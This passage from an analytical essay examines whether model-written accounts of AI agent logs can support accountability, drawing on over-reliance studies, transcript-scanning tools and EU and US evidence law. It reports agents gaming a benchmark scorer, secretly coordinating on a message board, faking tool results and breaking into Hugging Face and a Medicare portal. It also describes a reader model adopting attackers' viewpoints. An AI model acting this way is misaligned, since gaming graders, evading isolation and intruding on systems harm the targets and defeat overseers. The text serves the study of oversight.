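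*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a preregistered experiment with 308 people, that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people follow the prediction more often, whether the prediction was right or wrong, and didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

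Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a possible remedy, showing people arguments both for and against an AI's answer. Five groups of 25 people judged AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. People accepted 54% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw an explanation in favour of the answer, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against it. Each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of this size could be chance. People found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. When people saw the reasoning that the AI had actually written before answering, they found only 56.5% of it helpful for this purpose.

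### Citations and stated uncertainty

Citations help people who check them. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect responses when those responses came with sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who verified the sources got better at deciding when to rely on an answer, although some overreliance remained.

Most people don't follow citations. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users clicked on references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. These were the highest rates of any system in the study, yet users were satisfied with nearly all the systems. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, and that five citations added no further trust. People trusted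 answers less when the citations were random, so some readers must have noticed a problem. Readers would get no such warning from a pointer to line 6, since that line is about the right refund and contains the right words.

Telling people how uncertain an AI system is sometimes improves their decisions. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered people's trust in an AI system and made their answers more accurate. But Palod and colleagues describe an older experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy without improving their decisions. Readers also can't use a single score for a whole explanation, such as 80%, to identify which of its five claims is false.

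The wording also has to be direct. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how language models correct false statements, using English, German and Chinese speakers. The corrections were often indirect or mixed with agreement, and most did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. For a busy manager, "Neither search result shows any damage" is therefore better than "The agent reported damage, although the available records may not fully establish it", because it is shorter and much harder to misunderstand.

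### Whether experts do better

Readers do better if they are experts in the work itself. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and skill was self-rated, but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So a manager who uses agents every day may be no better at checking a refund than one who doesn't, but someone who knows how the shop handles damage claims probably is.

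Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern. Without any explanation, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged correctly 80% of the time, while those who said they couldn't solve it judged correctly 47% of the time. A one-sided explanation raised the second group's accuracy to only 51%.

Even experts don't always check work carefully. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, reports that software developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct, but the hidden errors in the programming study passed such tests. In *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of the 30 academic reviewers who answered a survey did not thoroughly check the references in the papers they reviewed.

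Seeing a failure can make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants in the programming study caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly. When a task without errors came in between, they caught one of 11. They also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had turned out. The study had no group without this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, planting errors and telling people which ones they missed seems a promising way to train checkers as well as test them.

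### Compared with people who have no explanation

The strongest objection is that people also misread logs without a model's help, so the fair comparison is with people reading logs unaided, not with a perfect reader. In Joshi's study of failed programming runs, people did better with a model's explanation than with the raw trace alone. But their average accuracy combines cases where the explanation was right with cases where it was wrong, and premise 5 is only about wrong explanations.

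The figures from Irons and colleagues allow a rough separation. People with the explanation accepted more of the right answers than people with the full article (98% against 91%) and caught fewer of the wrong ones (41% against 74%). If these rates stayed the same whatever the share of wrong answers, the explanation would produce more correct judgements overall whenever fewer than about 18% of the answers were wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong:

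| | Errors missed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 13 | 87 |
| Model's explanation | 30 | 18 |

The explanation is better for a developer who wants to fix most faults quickly, because it leads to fewer mistakes and takes about half the time, but it is worse for someone who might lose a job because of one of the 30 missed errors.

So the reply is a good argument for using explanations, but it doesn't show that premise 5 is true. People who read a fluent account of a log often miss its errors, and usually feel confident when they do. In the same experiment, people who saw only the relevant passages, without a model's argument, caught about as many errors as those with the full article, in less time. This suggests a more modest design, which for order 5512 would mean showing the manager lines 2 and 3 directly beneath the sentence about damage.

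## Reconstructing an incident from thousands of logs

A manager checking one doubtful refund can read two lines of its log. If the shop's agent handles 100,000 refunds a year, nobody can read all the logs, and after a large incident investigators may have more text than a team could read in years. At that scale, a reader model also selects which logs a person opens. This makes Premise 5 harder to meet, because people have to find errors in the accounts they read and also notice what the model left out.

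### One question for every transcript

With most tools for reading transcripts in bulk, a user writes a question, such as "Did the agent issue a refund without evidence of damage?" A language model answers it for each transcript and attaches a label. Software then groups similar answers, and a person reads a sample.

The question has to be precise. According to Transluce, its tool Docent turns vague concepts such as "cheating" into a detailed decision procedure that a model judge can apply reliably. For refunds, the procedure would have to specify whether a customer's word counts as evidence. Users can also label some runs themselves and use the labels to improve the judge. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk that introduces Docent, notes that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user. Similarly, an accuracy figure for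 a model that looks for bad refunds means little if two managers disagree about which refunds were bad.

In Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a language model carries out much of the investigation. The model queries a database for anything software can count exactly, such as refunds above 50 euros, and reads individual transcripts for the rest. Its report cites every run behind each claim, so a reader can spot-check a claim that cites 300 runs by opening ten at random.

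Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lets users write "scanners", which either ask a language model a question about a transcript or search for a fixed pattern of text. The tool accepts logs from several systems, including the AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect. It can also split transcripts that are too long for the model. Users can measure a scanner's accuracy against human-labelled examples. They need to do this for each new question, because a scanner that reliably finds refusals may be poor at finding unsupported refunds.

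A stronger test is to act on what the tool finds. Transluce's *Introducing Docent* reports that Docent found software packages missing from a set of test tasks called InterCode. Adding the packages raised the success rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from 68.6% to 78%. The diagnosis was clearly useful, but the result doesn't show how many faults Docent missed.

### One hundred bad refunds in 100,000

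Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 refunds lacked evidence of damage. The reader model flags 90% of the logs for those refunds and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad logs | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 good logs | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. If p is the share of logs that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

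share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

There are 999 good logs for every bad one, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. The rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

The flags are still useful for deciding what to read. At 12 minutes a log, a person could review all 1,089 flagged logs in about 218 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for the whole collection. But the shop would do harm if it treated each flag as a finding and disciplined whoever had approved the refund.

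A second model could review the flags first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would keep 81 real cases and about ten false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. Missed cases would rise from 10 to 19. Models often make the same errors, so more of the false flags would probably remain.

The missed logs are the harder problem. A person who read 1,000 unflagged logs at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. Planting known bad logs takes less work as a way to measure the detection rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes a large test. If the model flagged none of 100 good logs, its true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, and then fewer than 3% of the shop's flags would be right.

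### The records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each task required an agent to attack a program through one specified weakness and return a secret string as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave one another messages. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

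On 26 August, OpenAI published its own technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR had earlier acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

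The investigators worked from two records. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. In it, the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If each transcript were two million tokens long, one person would need about 100 hours to read one transcript and 65 working years to read them all.

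The first transcripts the investigators received left out most of the attack. OpenAI had assembled about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. To see what was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and found the transcripts for 25%.

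OpenAI then used a simpler rule, supplying the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. In these, the investigators found the probable writer of 99 out of 100 random messages and the exact action for 93. They conclude that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That claim is slightly too strong, because one failure in 100 gives a 95% interval that starts just below 95%, and because a language model did the tracing. It is still a good check, and other investigators could use it wherever two records overlap.

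The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Many transcripts were also missing some activity because the agent's software environment had reset or the recording had stopped early.

At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but more thorough faking might have been undetectable. Agents could also have altered the board, because they had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think significant alterations are unlikely but can't rule them out.

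Evidence beyond those records also links OpenAI's agents to the attack. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

### Twelve sweeps by GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. The investigators ran twelve sweeps, and in each one the model searched all the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to alert a human. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, searched some of the transcripts again and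 wrote a summary. The investigators read many of the summaries and checked selected passages themselves.

One of these sweeps produced the figure of about 700 attackers. False alarms have little effect on that count because more than half of the agents took part. At the error rates in the refund example, a model reading 1,300 transcripts, 700 of them from attackers, would flag 630 correctly and six wrongly.

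The search for attempts to alert humans was much more like the refund problem. It returned ten cases, but only three to six were real, and in those the agents considered alerting someone but didn't. The four to seven false alarms came from roughly 0.5% or less of the approximately 1,300 transcripts, but they made up around half of the results. The conclusion that agents very rarely considered telling anyone depends less on these false alarms than on how many cases the model missed, which the investigators don't estimate.

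Fixed text patterns had the same difficulty with rare events. The investigators used them to search for messages that agents had set up to send automatically when the test's scoring program ran. The patterns matched 351 entries, but the investigators expect most of these to be false positives.

Sorting messages by topic was also unreliable. A model sorted them into 56 categories, which the investigators combined into broader groups. They merged two of those groups because the model couldn't reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer.

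### Errors the investigators caught

The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent". They had no time to read much of what several sweeps found.

The investigators caught some errors. One copy of the model left out a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another copy invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for deception missed the faked tool results, and a later sweep designed to find them still missed those of the agent that had started the board. The investigators themselves mistook a name that kept appearing in the messages for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent.

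Bias was harder to deal with. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another copy of the model review the episode, but it didn't correct the bias and replied that the first copy might have overstated the problem.

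GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. A reader model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, though it might have made some of the same errors.

Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes. They also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the model. Both claims are plausible, but they count against premise 5. Three experts who knew the model was unreliable still found some of its errors late, and they expect that others remain in their report.

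### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer, the program that graded their work, was built.

Their best argument is that the agents could already get the answers. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also inspect their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the strings alone would have earned full marks. Agents that expected the check had good reason to look for information about the scorer. Many had also concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had less reason to look for a legitimate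 solution.

The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
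| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to show which reason mattered more. When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. The investigators consider many of these cases ambiguous, since a record of another run could reveal a solution or show how the scorer worked. They did not have time to inspect the labels closely. The labels also depend on written reasoning, which can leave out what drove a choice.

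A better test would have been for OpenAI to rerun the agents and give half of them a full description of the scorer at the start. If agents joined attacks mainly to get information about the scorer, far fewer of those given the description should have joined one. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

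### Where the reports differ

OpenAI's explanation is closer to the earlier one. Its report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The labels are consistent with both motives, so the disagreement is mostly about which came first. It still matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to learn how the scorer works.

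OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is strong evidence that apparently impossible tasks led agents to use the board. It is more informative than either side's reading of the agents' motives and requires very little interpretation of what they wrote, but it doesn't show what they hoped to find at Hugging Face.

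The reports also seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs used by its graders and monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found faked results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

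Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI also examined earlier training and the agents' later attack on its own systems. It reviewed "millions of model rollouts" (a rollout is a single run) and found that cheating and probing of infrastructure had become more common during training that contributed to the main model. OpenAI doesn't explain how it read these runs, what part language models played, or how anyone checked the results. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, every million runs without cheating or probing would produce 10,000 false flags. A constant rate wouldn't create a rising trend, but the rate could change as the runs became longer or more complicated.

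OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The claim concerns one incident that OpenAI already knew about, and the report also gives no figure for how many false alerts staff normally receive, which would partly determine whether they acted on a real one.

People outside OpenAI can check very little of this. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so any other reasoning in their report is paraphrased. They sometimes mark phrases whose meaning they were unsure of, but readers have no transcripts to compare them with.

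## What accountability requires beyond an explanation

Suppose all five premises were true of order 5512: the log is complete, the account matches it, reruns have shown what led to the payment, the agent's reasons are known, and the manager has checked every sentence of the account. The manager would then know why the agent paid 80 euros, but not who has to answer for the payment or what happens if the answer is inadequate.

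### An actor, a forum and a duty to answer

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to answer for its conduct to a forum, which questions the actor and judges that conduct. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but researchers have since applied the definition to AI. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes several actors, such as developers and users, who answer to several forums, sometimes for only one aspect of a system.

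Bovens divides the definition into seven elements. The table applies them to the company that supplied the refund agent and to a reader model, with the shop's manager as the forum.

| Element | Supplier of the agent | Reader model |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the forum | A contract with the shop | None of its own |
| Duty to come forward | Yes, if the contract or the law creates one | None |
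| Explaining and justifying | Its staff can do both | It can explain, or draft a justification for someone else |
| The actor's own conduct | It designed and sold the agent | It took no part in the refund |
| Questions | Its staff can answer and produce documents | It can answer from the log |
| Judgment | The manager can find that it fell short | The manager can judge only the account |
| Consequences | It may lose money or the contract | It has nothing to lose |

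The refund agent made the payment, but it lacks the money, officers and legal duties that allow an organisation to count as an actor despite not being human. Switching the agent off would prevent further bad refunds, but the shop would bear the cost. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although their increasingly human-like presentation encourages users to treat them as accountable. An account that ended with "I apologise for this refund" would reinforce that mistaken impression.

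Bovens argues that accountability differs from volunteering information because it carries the possibility of consequences, even informal ones such as bad publicity. Transparency alone isn't enough, because nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation publishes. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues describe their robot's tamper-evident recorder as the component that provides accountability, but by Bovens's definition it provides evidence that a forum could use.

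So the five premises don't establish the conclusion, even if they are all true. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causes and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and to the reasons given, and being able to sanction misconduct. The premises cover facts, causes and reasons. They include no standard, such as a rule on whether the agent may take a customer's word for small claims, and none of them establishes that anyone can sanction misconduct.

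The premises aren't all necessary either. If the supplier's contract had promised to repay every refund made without evidence of damage, the supplier would owe the shop 80 euros whatever the agent's reasons were. The manager would need proof that the agent made the refund without that evidence, but wouldn't need to explain line 4.

### Both sides, premise by premise

A generated account may still help a forum do its work, or it may get in the way.

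| Premise | How an account can help | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete record | A reader may notice a gap, such as the missing reply from the payment service | A smooth story hides gaps, and the operator may keep the story and delete the log |
| 2. Faithful account | Each sentence can point to a line that both sides can inspect | The party under scrutiny may choose the model, the prompt and the draft |
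| 3. Cause | The forum gets a hypothesis to test | Attention settles on one step of the run and away from the people who set the agent up |
| 4. Reasons | An affected person can challenge a false assumption | The agent's stated reason passes for the company's justification |
| 5. Errors found | More people are able to look | Fewer of them may open the log |

The main argument for such accounts is that they let more people understand what the log records. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, list three questions that people ask about an agent's output: why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. A customer can't answer any of these from a raw log, and a regulator with a small staff and a million log lines is in much the same position. If only the operator's engineers can read the log, the operator decides in practice what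 everyone else learns from it.

This is a good reason to produce accounts, but it doesn't settle who should produce them. Suppose the supplier writes the account of order 5512 for the shop, and each draft has a 20% chance of leaving out the timeout. If the supplier generates ten independent drafts and sends the one it likes best, there is about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one of them leaves out the timeout. Every sentence in such a draft could be true, and the supplier might sincerely think it had chosen the clearest version.

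The shop could run its own reader model, but it also has an interest in the outcome because it wants its money back. It would be fairer for both sides to agree on the model and the prompt before any dispute, share the log, and keep every draft. Reviewers could then start with the sentences where the accounts differ. Even the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on a model made by OpenAI, the company under scrutiny. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid when one company holds both the records and the best tools for reading them.

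An account can also spread responsibility so thinly that nobody holds it. "The search failed, the model drew a wrong conclusion, and the payment tool accepted the request" could be a faithful account, but it describes three component failures and mentions no person's actions. *Follow the Norm* lists this "problem of many hands" among the barriers to AI accountability.

### Dividing responsibility by calculation

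Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose to solve the problem of many hands with better records of provenance, meaning where something came from and what contributed to it. They point out that an agent can break a rule even if each of its parts has passed its own safety review. For example, the mail search and the payment tool might both work as designed, but nobody has tested what happens when the mail search fails and the payment tool is still available.

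Their method first estimates each party's causal contribution to the harm:

contribution = P(harm) − P(harm if the party's decisions are neutralised)

It then tests whether the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, judged by what a well-informed person in that role would have expected, so failing to investigate is no excuse. If so, the party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution. Otherwise its share is zero. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as standards bodies and regulators.

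The invented figures below extend the earlier reruns, in which 70% of runs with a timeout ended in an unsupported refund.

| Party and decision | Unsupported refunds if neutralised | Contribution | Share if all could foresee it | Share if the mail provider could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail provider: a search that times out | 10% | 60 points | 33% | 0% |
| Shop: refunds without approval | 5% | 65 points | 36% | 54% |
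| Supplier: no rule for failed searches | 15% | 55 points | 31% | 46% |

The contributions add up to 180 points, although the total risk was 70%, because changing any one decision would have prevented most of the refunds. The shares are based on the assumption that institutions bear none of the responsibility. They also depend heavily on foreseeability, which can't be determined from logs. Deciding that the mail provider couldn't have known about the refund agent moves a third of the responsibility onto the other two parties.

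The equations also leave the size of the institutions' share open. They make the parties' shares proportional to their contributions and give institutions the remainder. The shop's share could be 54% or 5.4%, with institutions taking the difference, and both would satisfy the definitions. Someone has to choose between such values, and Hu and colleagues accept that filling in the shares requires human judgment about foreseeability, authority and obligation "that technical systems cannot produce on their own".

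Their experiments test the narrower question of whether software can predict from the first part of a run that the run will fail. On four sets of test tasks, their monitors did much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. Such predictions could help a shop stop a bad refund before the money leaves. But a state that often comes before failure may not cause it. In their worked example, one warning state is a badly aimed search query, with a failure risk of 0.51. They attribute it to the search tool's developer, for not specifying what the tool should retrieve. The risk score supports the warning, but blaming the developer requires a further argument, which is missing from the example.

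Hu and colleagues respond to the objection that detailed records are expensive and favour large companies by arguing that lack of trust limits the use of agents more than the cost of records does. They cite research on public acceptance of self-driving cars. Their argument is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but less so for a shop that has to explain an 80-euro refund. A second objection is that people with different values will never agree on how to weigh legal, moral and professional responsibility. Hu and colleagues reply that their method at least makes the weights visible, so that people can argue about them. This is an advantage over an account that only implies the weights through its choice of adjectives, but a supplier with more bargaining power than the shop could write weights that favour itself into the contract.

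Hu and colleagues also call provenance the "necessary condition" for responsible agents, which seems too strong. The supplier's promise to repay unsupported refunds would work with a few documents and no causal estimates. They note that their method can still identify the responsible parties without full provenance.

Some systems already keep parts of the record that accountability requires. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant in which separate software records each tool call, the model in use and the files that changed. When the software can't determine which step changed a file, it marks the attribution as uncertain. *Agent libOS* (2026) links each model call to the tools, decisions and people connected with it and lists any missing evidence. The links aren't meant to show that one event caused another. *AI Identity* (2026) states that provenance can establish where an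 agent came from and how someone built it, but can't prove why the agent acts as it does.

### When every part has an explanation

A complete explanation of each component may still not explain the whole system. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical investigator who has a map of the pixels that mattered to a vision model, the weights a language model gave to each word, and a log of tool calls. These are in different units, and no formula combines them into a finding about what went wrong. A mistake in perception may also narrow the agent's reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool two steps after that, and cause a visible failure only at the end.

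Running many tasks at once makes this worse. If the shop's agent was handling 200 customers, the other 199 customers' searches may have helped overload the mail system and cause the timeout on line 3. An account of order 5512 based only on its own six lines couldn't include that cause.

Zhu and colleagues also warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which blame for a system's error falls on the person who was supposed to oversee it. Suppose the shop responds to order 5512 by having an employee approve every refund, at a rate of 300 an hour, or 12 seconds each. When the next bad refund goes through, an account that ends "approved by an employee" will match the record. But to judge the employee fairly, the manager would also have to know who set the rate.

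A defender of generated accounts could reply that reader models are useful because they can combine different kinds of material. Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an explanation of a whole run should cover the full sequence, link to observable evidence, reflect what the system did, and support replay and oversight. An account that met all four criteria would answer much of the technical complaint. Zhu and colleagues report no experiments, and their claim that system failures can't be reduced to explanations of the parts looks too general, since a short run like order 5512 can fail for reasons anyone can list.

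The reply is less effective against the crumple zone. A model can combine a vision error and a tool error in its explanation if both are in the log, but the log doesn't contain the decision to approve 300 refunds an hour. Zhu and colleagues want regulators to require explanations of whole decision sequences and of how agents interact. It would make sense for those explanations to also cover the staffing and approval rules in place at the time.

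### What European law requires

The main record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, and AI in some products already covered by EU safety law. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to explanations from logs.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
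| 12 | Mainly the provider, who builds the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, with the same exception |
| 86 | The deployer | Give affected people clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

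Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it specifies their contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't expressly require a company to log written reasoning, the system prompt or the model version. Article 86 covers a decision based on a system's output in most of the listed sensitive uses if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

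According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in a later chapter than the logging duties. In practice, Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the rules for deciding that are among those postponed.

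None of the four articles mentions explanations written by a language model. An account written afterwards couldn't replace the logs, because Article 12 requires automatic recording of events. Article 86 does not appear to stop an employer from having a model draft the explanation for a rejected job applicant. The employer is still responsible for providing that explanation, and a fluent letter that gives the wrong main reason would not be a meaningful one.

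Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a request can come after the log has been deleted. If an applicant asks in the eighth month and the employer deleted the log after six, a model can still write an explanation from whatever summary remains, but nobody can check it. A related weakness, according to Raza and colleagues, is that the explanation methods mentioned in such frameworks mostly come from work on models that make a single prediction.

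Probably none of this would apply to the refund agent, since refunding a parcel isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The shop's rights against its supplier would come mainly from their contract and ordinary commercial law.

### A stalled American rule on machine evidence

In the United States, a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would have dealt more directly with a model's account. Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence* that a party offering machine-generated evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The party would need to show that the output was based on sufficient facts or data and came from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

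Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) describes the rule as limited to output that amounts to an expert opinion. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of a fraud defendant who offers a forensic accounting report written by AI. A reader model's claim that the timeout caused the refund would be similar. To have it admitted, the shop would presumably need a complete log, the model's measured error rates on similar logs, and evidence that someone had checked this claim.

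The proposed rule has not advanced. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) record two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In May the committee decided against sending the proposal forward, and in June its parent committee returned it for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small autumn conference on the draft. Bloomberg Law estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

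Critics of the proposed rule disagreed about what was wrong with it. According to Williams's Proskauer article, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702, the existing rule on experts, already covered AI evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, or WLF (2026), an advocacy group, objected that "machine-generated evidence" could literally mean any computer printout. On that reading, the rule might cover the refund log as well as the account of it, which would be strange, because a log entry that a tool call returned a timeout contains no opinion. Becker, a lawyer, argued in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that AI output isn't testimony and contains no human opinion.

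The lack of a witness can support either side. Rules designed for witnesses may not fit. But a lawyer can ask a human expert under oath why the report leaves out the timeout, and an expert who lies risks prosecution or damage to their reputation. A party with an important case would do better to have an expert read the log, use the model as an aid, and testify in person. For now, Rule 707 neither admits nor excludes a model-written account, and American federal judges have to apply the existing rules.

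### The Medicare portal

A case from 2026 shows that recording, reading and reporting are separate problems. In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

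| Interval | Dates in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| First reading to confirmed weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office | From 10 September | 9 days |

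OpenAI's logs seem to have been good enough to find the incident and describe what the model did. The email said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. It also said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, but that claim depends on how complete OpenAI's logs were. The sources don't show what the portal's own logs contained. Prime Minister Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal may have logged too little, or nobody may have checked its logs.

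The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face attack. No team could read billions of runs without software, but the reports don't describe what part language models played, so the case is not evidence for or against using them to read logs.

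OpenAI attributed the next delay, in reporting, to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking was reasonable, since a search through billions of runs can produce many false alarms, but a short warning marked as preliminary would have let the agency examine its own logs in August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

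The email was short and fairly clear, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, dates the agency's first request for details to 22 September, 12 days after the email. So the government had a readable explanation before it acted as a forum by asking a question.

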